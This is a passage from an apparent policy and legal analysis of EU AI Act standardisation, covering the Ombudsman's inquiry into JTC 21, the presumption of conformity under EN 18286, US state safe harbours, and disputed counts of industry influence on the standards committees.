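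The Commission had already answered some of these points in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), where it wrote that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce, or for how they produce it. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry with a letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She found the Commission's statement difficult to reconcile with the Court's demand in *James Elliott* for "detailed monitoring". She also accepted part of the critics' premise, writing that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect its files.

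In its reply of February 2026, the Commission shifted its emphasis. It described its role as central before, during and after the drafting and fully accepted responsibility for monitoring, but insisted that it may not interfere in technical content. This position is awkward because the reasoning of *James Elliott* weakens as the committees become more independent, while greater Commission control makes it harder to treat their meetings as a private matter.

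On confidentiality, the Commission said that its digital department did not directly receive JTC 21's agendas and minutes, and held no documents that gave the experts' affiliations. The online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. The Commission's point about minutes is less convincing, because CEN-CENELEC uploads them to the platform after each meeting, and five officials in the unit that supervises the AI Act can open JTC 21's folders there. EU access law covers documents that an institution has received and possesses, so the Commission may be right on a strict reading, but its staff can read papers that the public cannot request. The Commission issued its refusal after the complaint, and Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked it for a review but did not.

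The Commission also argued that even if it did hold the papers, it would have to refuse to release them because doing so would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. It said the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling does not cover drafts and minutes, which are not part of EU law because a draft has no legal effect before it is cited. The commercial argument is plausible for a draft that CEN-CENELEC's members will later sell. It is much weaker for a list of experts and their employers, which has little commercial value, although data protection rules may limit what the list can include. The Commission noted that anyone can comment during the public enquiry or apply to join through a national standards body. By the enquiry, though, the working group has already settled many of its disagreements, and the public cannot see who argued for what.

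The Commission rejected the expert-group rules because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applied to JTC 21, it said, the rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to copy the rule, but it does not answer the demand for disclosure. CEN-CENELEC could require experts to name their employers and clients without excluding anyone. On that, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. (The two sides also disagreed about how many of the experts come from industry.)

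In April 2026 Anjinho asked for a meeting (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She praised the Commission's cooperation but thought that important issues remained. She pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished and approved standards, and had taken no position on whether the public interest might also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. A court could therefore still reject the Commission's interpretation that the ruling does not extend to these documents.

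European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In her summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she credited the Commission with taking concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewing the substance of standards, and working to bring in more civil society groups. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get standards bodies to open up their procedures, and suggested several ways to do so. Two days later her office announced the result under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

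The decision is a moderate success for the Commission, because it contains no formal finding against it and leaves CEN-CENELEC's confidentiality rules in place. It does not settle whether lawmaking may be delegated to private bodies, because an ombudsman judges whether officials have behaved properly under the existing system and cannot annul a standard or find that the system breaches the treaties. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC, as private bodies, are outside her jurisdiction. Legislators could go further in the new Standardisation Regulation that the Commission has proposed to replace the 2012 one (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

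### Common specifications as an alternative

The legal scholar Karen Yeung has proposed that the Commission use common specifications for politically disputed matters and leave the rest to standards. A common specification gives the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but the Commission adopts it as a legal act. Anyone can read it in the Official Journal without logging in or paying, and a public authority is accountable for its contents.

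Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, common specifications are a fallback. Article 41 lets the Commission adopt them only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request, or delivered a standard that does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the subject, and none expected within a reasonable time. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal its own specification. The fundamental rights ground gives Yeung's proposal some basis in existing law, but the Commission could not reserve a subject for itself from the start unless legislators amended the Act.

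In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications, despite its concern about delays. It preferred to consider guidance to fill the gaps, but would reconsider common specifications if a finished standard proved unsatisfactory. Guidance would be quicker to produce, but it would not give providers a presumption of conformity.

Common specifications would be more democratic than standards, though perhaps less democratic than the proposal implies. The Commission drafts them after consulting an advisory forum that includes industry and civil society, and a committee of member-state officials votes on them. The European Parliament can object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, but cannot veto it. Companies would lobby the Commission instead of joining a working group, and the largest would still have the most staff for this.

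The proposal also depends on separating political questions from technical ones, which is easier for some subjects than for others. The Commission could set a maximum error rate for a medical system and let engineers write the test. But as the cigarette case showed, the choice of test can change what the limit means, so the Commission would have to understand the test before setting the limit. The questions are harder to separate for bias, because choosing what to measure is most of the political decision.

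Even so, the idea seems sound for a few questions, such as which fairness measure a hiring system must satisfy or how much residual risk is acceptable in a medical device. A dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts in 2025, so they should be able to write a few thresholds with outside advice. If the aim is democratic control, though, the most contested thresholds belong in the Act itself or in delegated acts, which are Commission rules that Parliament can veto.

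## What legal protection compliance gives AI developers

Both sides of the argument over delegation assume that following a standard protects a developer, but how much it does depends on who is acting against the developer. A regulator imposing a fine, a customer suing over a contract and a rejected applicant claiming compensation rely on different rules, and the same standard may matter a great deal under one set of rules and very little under another.

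### What the AI Act presumes

The presumption of conformity comes from Article 40 of the AI Act (amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*). For high-risk systems, it applies to the essential requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. It covers only the requirements that the standard itself covers, so following a standard on logging creates no presumption of conformity with the requirements on bias. Article 40 also allows for standards on general-purpose models, but the standards now in preparation are for high-risk systems.

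According to the European Commission, the presumption of conformity puts the burden of proof on public authorities, who must show that a system following a cited standard does not conform. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the law firm CMS's guide to the draft of EN 18286, explains that the presumption can be rebutted. An authority might show that the provider did not actually follow the standard, or that the standard does not cover the requirement at issue.

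The authority might also find that the provider followed the standard faithfully but the system still fails the legal requirement, which means the standard is defective. The Act lists causes that an authority must consider when it reports a non-compliant system, and one of them is "shortcomings in the harmonised standards", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If the Commission agrees that the standard is at fault, it must open the formal objection procedure, under a provision reproduced by ai-act-law.eu. Until that procedure ends, other providers can presumably keep relying on the standard.

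Common specifications would be harder to ignore than a harmonised standard because, under the European Commission's *Article 41*, a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change Article 41 or the basic presumption in Article 40. It requires the Commission to request standards that help companies, such as makers of AI medical devices, comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. It also copied a rule into the AI Act from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on digital products. Under that rule, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

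For some providers, the most valuable benefit is avoiding an outside audit. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a company that sells high-risk biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent assessor authorised by a government.

### What EN 18286 covers

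Every harmonised standard for the AI Act has an Annex ZA, which matches its clauses to articles of the law. In the 2025 draft of EN 18286, CMS found that the annex maps the standard to Article 17, which obliges providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The match is thorough. It covers all thirteen elements of Article 17(1), from the compliance strategy to verification, supplier control, incident reporting and the assignment of responsibilities. For most of the requirements on the AI system itself, the draft refers providers to other standards, which CMS lists by their draft numbers:

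| AI Act | Subject | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Risk management | prEN 18228 |
| Article 10 | Data quality and bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 |
| Articles 12–14 | Record-keeping, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229, part 1 |
| Article 15 | Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229, part 2 |
| Article 15 | Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 |
| Article 17 | Quality management | EN 18286 |

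The legal coverage of EN 18286 is much more modest than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggested when it announced the finished standard with the words "This standard changes everything."

The presumption of conformity may even be narrower than the Commission intended. Article 40(1) grants it for Section 2 of Chapter III, but Article 17 is in Section 3. Article 40(1) also refers to AI systems that conform to a standard, while EN 18286 mostly sets out how an organisation should run itself. On a literal reading, then, following EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity with Article 17.

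The legislators probably did not intend this gap. The paragraph they added to Article 40 in 2026 mentions a presumption for obligations in both sections, and the Commission ordered a quality management standard and then cited it. A court would have good reason to read the article broadly, since the citation would otherwise have very little effect. But the legislators did not close the gap when they added that paragraph, so a provider cannot be sure that a court would read it that way.

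### A hiring system that complies and discriminates

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications, and the Act's high-risk duties, which the 2026 amendments postponed, already apply to it. The company meets every requirement in EN 18286. Its software has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down applicants with gaps in employment, which disadvantages people who have been out of work because of a disability. The company tested for bias by sex and ethnic origin but not by disability, because it had no data on applicants' health.

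A company can sell hiring software without an outside check, because Article 43 of the EU AI Act prescribes internal control for hiring systems and does not involve a notified body. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider itself verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation and checks its development process. Following EN 18286 therefore does not save the company an external audit, because the Act does not require one.

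A rejected applicant can complain to the national market surveillance authority, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 170* describes. If the authority has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk, the European Commission's *Article 79* requires it to evaluate the system against all the Act's requirements, including Article 10 on data and bias. EN 18286 gives the company no presumption of conformity with Article 10. The company's lack of health data is a weak excuse, since the Act lets providers process sensitive data to detect bias where this is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. The company's records may also count against it, because a good quality management system shows which tests the company ran and which it did not.

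If the authority finds a breach, it can order the company to fix the software or take it off the market, normally within 15 working days. The company could also face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

The presumption would matter far more if the company had also followed a cited standard on bias, and that standard had not called for tests for disability bias. The authority would then have to show that Article 10 requires more than the standard. If it argued that the standard was at fault, the Commission would have to judge a document it had approved. A national authority with few technical staff might well decide to pursue an easier case.

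Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, an authority that finds that a system complies with the whole Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must require the company to remove the risk. The Commission then reviews whether the measure was justified. Full compliance would therefore protect the hiring company from a fine for breaching the Act's requirements, but not from having to change its product.

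None of this compensates the applicant, who would have to rely on other laws for that. A recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya makes clear that the AI Act leaves existing remedies fully applicable. The obvious defendant is the employer. EU employment law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. The AI Act's presumption puts the burden of proof on the opposite side. Facts that suggest discrimination are hard to gather, because an applicant rarely sees how the software ranked anyone else.

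The employer might then try to recover its losses from the software company under their contract. *James Elliott*, the Irish case about pyrite in crushed rock, suggests that the presumption of conformity would not decide that dispute either.

Product liability law would not help this applicant much. The European Commission's *Commission services analysis of the links* (2024) explains that the revised Product Liability Directive gives eligible victims a right to claim compensation. The directive applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and its recitals exclude discrimination as a ground for liability on its own. The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove that a company was at fault, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

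### Safe harbours in US states

A safe harbour is a legal rule that shields a company from liability or penalty if it followed a named standard or framework. Several US states have written or considered such rules for AI. These rules usually require the company to raise compliance as a defence and prove it.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. If the state's attorney general sued, a company could defend itself by showing both that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework. The defence applied only to suits by the attorney general, so it did not affect a rejected applicant's claim under existing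 discrimination law.

Legislators tried to rewrite the Colorado law in August 2025, failed to agree, and postponed its start from February to June 2026 so they could try again. The 2024 text is therefore better evidence of how a legislature designs such a defence than of what a developer in Colorado can rely on now.

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through feedback, through testing, or by following state agency guidelines. Discovery through internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify, though the law does not name it. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation.

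The hiring company would hardly need the safe harbour in Texas. The state prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a worse outcome for one group does not by itself prove intent. Federal law is a bigger threat. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against a supplier of screening software, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. Neither state's safe harbour is a defence to such a claim.

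It is also unclear what complying with the NIST framework means, because NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate and does not certify anyone. ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to audit, but an auditor would be certifying how the company manages AI. The Commission also found that standard unsuitable for the AI Act.

California considered a much stronger form of protection in SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025 that did not become law. The attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify AI systems. In an early version, certification would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits for personal injury or property damage. Unlike the Colorado and Texas defences, this one would have applied to lawsuits by people the system harmed. The certifiers would have depended on developers for business, which would have given them a reason to be lenient.

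SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, refers to standards but offers no safe harbour for following them. Large developers of frontier AI must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. The description can be brief, because the law does not name a standard that developers have to follow. But a developer that breaks its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so promising in the framework to follow a standard may increase its legal exposure.

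### How courts have treated compliance

Courts have dealt with similar defences for about a century, and in ordinary negligence and product cases they have usually treated compliance as evidence rather than a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey after their crews missed weather warnings because neither tug had a working radio. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a US appeals court still held the owners of these tugs responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The case concerned common practice rather than a written standard, but American courts have generally applied the same logic to safety regulations, treating them as a minimum.

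Compliance can still be persuasive evidence. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), an English judge rejected a claim over an artificial hip that had fractured. He said that compliance with appropriate mandatory standards could carry considerable weight because a regulator had decided what level of safety was appropriate, but that it was not an automatic defence. That reasoning helps an AI developer less when the standard lets the developer choose the level of safety.

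US law on medical devices contains a much stronger defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred state-law claims over a burst heart catheter because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved that particular device as safe and effective. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared through a quicker route, as substantially equivalent to an existing product. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full review and 20 on the quicker one. These rulings depended on the wording of a federal statute, so they do not transfer directly to AI. They do show how closely a public agency examined devices before their makers gained near-immunity, and no AI safe harbour tied to a management framework involves a similar review.

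The most troubling precedent for a standard like EN 18286 is the scandal over breast implants made by the French company PIP. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had assessed PIP's quality system and visited the company eight times, always by appointment. Meanwhile, PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. When a patient sued TÜV Rheinland, the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem. PIP's founder went to prison despite the company's approved quality system. The case shows that an approved quality system may reveal little about the product, even with an outside assessor, which the makers of hiring software will not have.

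### Whether the protection is a fair bargain

Developers have a good argument for some protection. Testing software for discrimination creates records that an opponent can use in court, which gives companies a reason not to test. Colorado's defence weakened that reason by rewarding companies that found and fixed faults. Standards can also spare a small firm the cost of working out what a vague law requires. That benefit may be smaller for EN 18286 than its publishers suggest, since the 2026 amendments already let small and medium-sized firms set up a quality management system in a simplified way.

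Critics reply that such rules let developers avoid accountability by completing paperwork. The text of the AI Act gives this criticism limited support, because the presumption of conformity is rebuttable and does not affect compensation claims. The criticism is stronger when applied to how the Act will work in practice. Most providers of high-risk systems outside regulated products will assess their own compliance, large companies can produce good documentation for a bad system, and an understaffed authority will hesitate to challenge a company that followed an approved standard.

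There is little evidence on whether safe harbours improve behaviour. Ohio has offered one since 2018 to companies sued over data breaches, if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework such as NIST's. Ohio would be a natural place to study their effect, though it would be difficult to separate that effect from other changes in cybersecurity since then.

Until there is better evidence, legislators should probably limit safe harbours to protection from penalties and require the company to have found and fixed the fault, as Colorado did. This keeps most of a company's incentive to test. Extending the protection to claims by injured people, as SB 813 would have done, makes them bear the cost of any harm the standard failed to prevent.

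## Membership counts: how far industry dominates the committees

Following a standard can protect a developer from a regulator, so it matters how many of the people writing it work for developers. Two counts of the membership of JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI Act standards, seem to contradict each other. A campaign group found that more than half of the members it could identify came from companies and consultancies. The committee surveyed its own experts and found that more than half came from civil society, public authorities or universities, or were independent.

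### The LinkedIn count

Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people involved in JTC 21 for its January 2025 report, and 78 of them (55%) worked for corporations or consultancies. The group compiled its own list because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's membership and the secretariat did not respond to a request for it. It searched LinkedIn for variants of "JTC21", then added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved and a few more from speaker profiles for talks and conferences. Fifty-four worked for corporations, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities and think tanks, and 13 for civil society organisations. The report does not classify the remaining 29, who probably include civil servants and staff of standards bodies.

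The list is incomplete, as the group acknowledged. The European Commission, which can see the register, put the number of experts at more than 200. Suppose there were exactly 200, including all 143 people on the list. If the missing 57 all worked outside industry, the share from companies and consultancies would fall to 39%, and if they all worked in industry, it would rise to about 68%. Neither extreme is likely, but the 55% figure is rough.

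Corporate Europe Observatory's method relies on members mentioning the committee online, so it probably overrepresents consultants and underrepresents officials. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act can use a seat on JTC 21 as advertising, while a civil servant gains little by mentioning one. The group saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee. Several people involved in the work told the group that its list seemed accurate, though it could not confirm every name.

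The count is better evidence that industry has a large presence than that "Big Tech" does. More than half of the 54 corporate members worked for European companies in fields such as telecoms, medical devices and cybersecurity, and most of these companies had one representative each. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for US companies. They made up about 9% of the whole list, roughly the same as civil society. The largest companies stand out because they send several people each. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list, Amazon had two and Google at least one. The group also found six former IBM employees and several people who had recently left Microsoft, Google or Huawei. The evidence that a few large companies dominate JTC 21 therefore comes mainly from insiders' accounts of its meetings.

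### The questionnaire

In March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, led by the trade union confederation ETUC, sent the committee's experts a questionnaire. It asked for their country, gender, past experience and the interest they represented, according to the June edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The European Commission cited the results in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, putting the combined share of academics, independents, public authorities and civil society at more than half. A year earlier, before it had official figures, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still the majority.

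The results are on CEN-CENELEC's online platform, which requires a login. The Commission's reply does not give how many people answered or the size of each group, so "more than half" could mean 51% or 70%. It also combines four groups that may want different things. Civil society could still hold about a tenth of the seats, as in the LinkedIn count, if academics and officials made up most of the combined group.

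### How both counts can be right

Some of the difference may come from who answered the survey. Suppose JTC 21 had 200 experts, 110 from companies and consultancies and 90 from elsewhere. If 40% of the industry experts and 60% of the others responded, there would be 44 answers from industry and 54 from the others, who would make up 55% of the answers but only 45% of the committee. Such a gap in response rates is plausible because a trade union body led the survey and civil society groups had the most interest in its results.

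The difference could come entirely from how consultants were classified. The Commission does not say which category they fell under in the questionnaire, and a self-employed consultant could reasonably choose "independent". The table shows Corporate Europe Observatory's own figures under different ways of classifying consultants, assuming that none of the 29 unclassified members belongs to industry.

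| Consultants counted as industry | Industry members | Share of 143 |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 54 + 24 = 78 | 55% |
| 17 of 24 | 54 + 17 = 71 | just under 50% |
| 12 of 24 | 54 + 12 = 66 | 46% |
| None | 54 | 38% |

Counting seven of the 24 consultants as independents rather than as industry members is enough to end industry's majority. If all 24 are counted as independents, 62% of the members on the same list are outside industry, which is consistent with the questionnaire.

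It seems wrong to count all consultants as industry or all of them as independent. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee and serve many large companies, so calling all their staff independent would be misleading. But some consultants work for small firms or public bodies, and those who sell help with compliance may even benefit from demanding standards. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent, so outsiders cannot reliably tell which ones represent industry.

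Membership may also have changed between the two counts. The Commission had urged national authorities to join and had funded outside experts from universities, small firms and civil society, but the counts were only a few months apart, a short time for a large shift. Industry probably holds about half the seats, counting the consultants who work for it, and civil society holds far fewer.

No fuller public count seems to have appeared since. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman still listed the composition of JTC 21 among unresolved concerns about transparency. CEN-CENELEC could publish the questionnaire's totals for each interest, along with the response rate, without identifying anyone. The Commission could also ask for a headcount in the reports that CEN and CENELEC must send it every six months. Those reports already have to describe how the two bodies have ensured appropriate representation.

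### National committees

A few national standards bodies publish the membership of their AI committees, so these figures do not depend on LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory examined three of them:

- In France, industry makes up more than half of AFNOR's committee, academics and researchers 18%, and civil society 4%.
- In Britain, industry makes up about half of BSI's committee and academics about a fifth. Two of the 89 members come from civil society.
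- In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members come from industry. The committee includes more branches of Philips, the Dutch electronics company, than civil society organisations.

Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* gives the corporate shares as 56% in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands. Corporate Europe Observatory calls the British share "over half", which fits if the number is 45 of 89.

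These three committees cover only three of the 34 countries in CEN and CENELEC, and countries that publish their membership lists may differ from those that don't. The figures still matter because only the national bodies vote on a draft. The French committee matters most of the three, since France is much larger than the Netherlands and an EEA majority can override the British vote.

National committees are supposed to work by consensus, so an industry majority does not automatically decide the country's vote. A united industry group can still block a position it dislikes, whereas the two civil society members in Britain would first have to persuade the committee that their objection was substantial.

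In early 2025 the consumer organisation ANEC set up a task force of nine people from eight countries and began preparing them to take part in their national committees, ETUC reported. Microsoft employees, meanwhile, regularly head at least three national delegations to JTC 21, including Ireland's, though heads of delegation have to present the position agreed in their own country.

### Members, drafters and editors

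Membership is a poor measure of who does the work. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. If three of those five worked for large developers, developers would be a majority of the writers even with only a tenth of the seats. Neither JTC 21 count separates the writers from the other members.

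This gap became more important in October 2025, when CEN-CENELEC's Technical Board asked JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish six of its most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would then see the texts for final comments. Some experts raised concerns, and the committee's chair prepared a plan that took these into account, according to ETUC's November 2025 newsletter. Using already active experts saves time but favours organisations that can pay someone to attend regularly. Both counts predate these groups, so they don't show who is in them.

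Attendance figures help only a little. More than 160 people took part in JTC 21's plenary meeting in May 2025, in person or online, but they included Commission officials and observers from Canada and Japan, and plenaries mostly deal with strategy and progress rather than detailed drafting. The Commission's description of the four recognised stakeholder organisations is more informative because it shows differences in participation that a membership count does not. ANEC has experts in every working group, while the environmental organisation ECOS seems to follow the work without taking an active part in technical discussions.

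Editors, who maintain the text of a draft and incorporate the changes the group agrees on, are easier to identify. In autumn 2024 JTC 21's chair published a progress table in which more than a third of the standards under development closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found seven ISO/IEC standards with a named editor, and six of the seven editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM. The sample is small, and there is little other evidence about the international committees. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a 2004 study of ISO in which industry and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%, but that study is much too old to describe SC 42.

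The standard on quality management shows that an editor's employer does not necessarily get its way. Marta Janczarski of Microsoft edited the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. According to one expert who worked on both committees, large US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use 42001 for the AI Act. JTC 21 instead wrote EN 18286, after the Commission found 42001 unsuitable. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously in October 2025. The Commission's power to refuse citation probably mattered more than the number of seats on either side. Companies may still have influenced the wording of EN 18286, but finding out how much would require comparing successive drafts with the comments on them.

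### Whether industry should have the most seats

The Commission defends a large role for industry. It told the Ombudsman that companies are the main users of harmonised standards and that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, so it is reasonable for companies to participate actively. It had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that clearly more civil society experts were involved in this work than in standards work for other product safety laws.

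This is a good argument for including many people from industry. A committee with no experience of building AI systems could easily demand a test that nobody can run. But the argument applies to all the companies that will use the standards, including a small maker of medical software that cannot spare anyone for meetings. It does not explain why one company should have four people on the committee. It also leaves out job applicants and patients, who will never use the standards but will bear much of the harm if they are too weak.

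Equal numbers would not necessarily solve this, because consensus does not depend on how many members each side has. One well-prepared objector who attends every meeting may achieve more than ten members who rarely come. It would probably help more to pay for at least one active expert from outside industry in each drafting group, including the small ones set up in 2025, and to publish how the group answered that expert's objections.

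## Interviews and inside accounts: how influence works and who is left out

Counting the participants cannot explain why one expert's wording ends up in a standard and another's does not. The public cannot attend the meetings, so most of what outsiders know about this comes from interviews with people who do.

### Four sets of interviews

The oldest interviews date from before the AI Act became law. Christine Galvagna interviewed seven people in spring 2022 for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023). She asked how JTC 21 planned to handle vague legal terms such as "appropriate level of accuracy", and what helped or hindered civil society groups. Three interviewees worked for trade unions or a consumer organisation, three worked for companies, and one was a professor of computer science and mathematics. All gave their names. She also polled a workshop of 25 people, fewer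 than half of whom answered. Most of the committee members she could identify declined an interview. JTC 21 had only just started, so her interviewees often drew on experience of older committees. Galvagna had ties to both sides, since she belonged to an ETUC task force on AI and the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab funded the project.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, spoke to more than ten people active in European AI standards for its January 2025 report on the influence of large technology companies. Several were anonymous. One, from a non-profit organisation, said the confidentiality rules were so broad that they could not even discuss who was on the committee. The group chose whom to quote, and it printed answers from the Commission but none from the companies it criticised.

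*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, with between 5 and 4,000 employees. They included Mistral, which builds language models, and Helsing, a defence company. The interviews covered how these organisations were preparing for the standards and what compliance would cost, so most interviewees saw the committees from outside. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI systems. Jäck works for the policy institute of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that has invested in both Mistral and Helsing. The paper recommends later deadlines and subsidies for start-ups, which would benefit companies like these.

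The newest study, *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026), examfines how the Commission tries to keep control of the standards bodies. Hennessy and Mügge interviewed ten people off the record between October 2024 and March 2025 and checked what they heard against more than fifty documents. They largely interviewed whoever they could get, and they paid more attention to officials than to civil society.

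None of these samples is random, so the interviews can show that something happens but not how often. ETUC supplied interviewees to both the Ada Lovelace Institute and Corporate Europe Observatory, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent.

### How large companies gain influence

The best-supported claim is that one company can be represented in several national delegations. Camille Dornier, who used to follow JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company with branches across Europe can join the national standards body in each country, pay the fees and ask for a place in each delegation. In a JTC 21 meeting, participants hear a speaker's name and country but not the speaker's employer. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries making very similar points, which looked like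 consensus until the expert realised that "they all have the same line manager". Dornier had also seen experts from the same company defend each other's comments while sitting in different delegations.

This breaks no rule, but it can mislead the working group's convenor, who has to judge whether there is consensus. Consensus depends on interests rather than numbers, so seven colleagues from one company should count as one interest. The convenor can count them that way only if they know who employs each speaker. CEN-CENELEC could solve much of the problem, without publishing anything, by asking every speaker to name their employer in meetings.

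The claim about consultants has less evidence. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to join national committees in countries where the companies have no office. The group does not identify a consultant who did this. The claim is plausible, but an outsider can hardly confirm or refute it while consultants' clients remain undisclosed.

Companies can also supply the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, said that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it straight away. Everyone else then proposes changes to that text, and the closer the final standard stays to the policy, the less the company has to change to comply. This may sometimes improve the standard,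 since a procedure engineers already use is more likely to work than one a committee has invented.

Basing standards on existing practice becomes a problem when that practice is not good enough. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, the consumer organisation, gave the Ada Lovelace Institute two examples from other industries. One was an international standard on how hot the surfaces of household appliances may get. ANEC had collected evidence from burns hospitals that the usual temperatures were unsafe, but the manufacturers preferred to keep them, in her view because better materials would cost more. The other was a European standard for lifts, written mainly by representatives of five large manufacturers. They set the colour contrast for the buttons too low for people with poor eyesight, and the Commission declined to cite the standard. These are one side's accounts of old disputes, but the lift case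 shows that Commission review can catch such a fault when it is measurable.

Companies gain a subtler kind of influence when their employees lead national delegations, as Microsoft employees regularly do. Corporate Europe Observatory does not report that any of the Microsoft employees departed from the agreed national position. One anonymous expert said the real influence is in how a delegate speaks. A delegate can abstain in a way that encourages others to object, or ask for clarification at a useful moment. Delegation leaders usually also have time to work on the national position before the European meeting. The claim about how delegates speak would be hard to check even if CEN-CENELEC published its minutes, because they would not record tone of voice.

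Sponsorship of standards meetings is easy to verify, but its effect is doubtful. In February 2024, shortly before the EU adopted the AI Act, Microsoft and the Irish standards body hosted a JTC 21 plenary at Microsoft's Dublin office. Amazon sponsored the Turin plenary that November, and academics and civil society groups criticized the sponsorship on LinkedIn. Nobody has linked either event to a particular decision. CEN-CENELEC could cheaply avoid suspicion of influence by paying for its own meeting rooms.

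Large companies can also follow a subject from one committee to another. Many of their experts sit on both JTC 21 and the international committee, SC 42. Interviewees recalled experts telling JTC 21 that they were about to discuss a file in SC 42. The four recognised stakeholder organisations have no automatic right to attend SC 42, and Dornier said taking part there too would double the resources they need.

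The Commission limits what companies can achieve by these means, since even a well-represented company gains little from a text the Commission will not cite. Hennessy and Mügge found that Commission officials had been exceptionally involved in working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. In late 2025 the Commission reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity and listed changes it needed before the standard could qualify for citation. ETUC reported that the drafting team then began a comprehensive rewrite. The Commission's check is weaker on rights, where the Act is vague.

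### What smaller participants face

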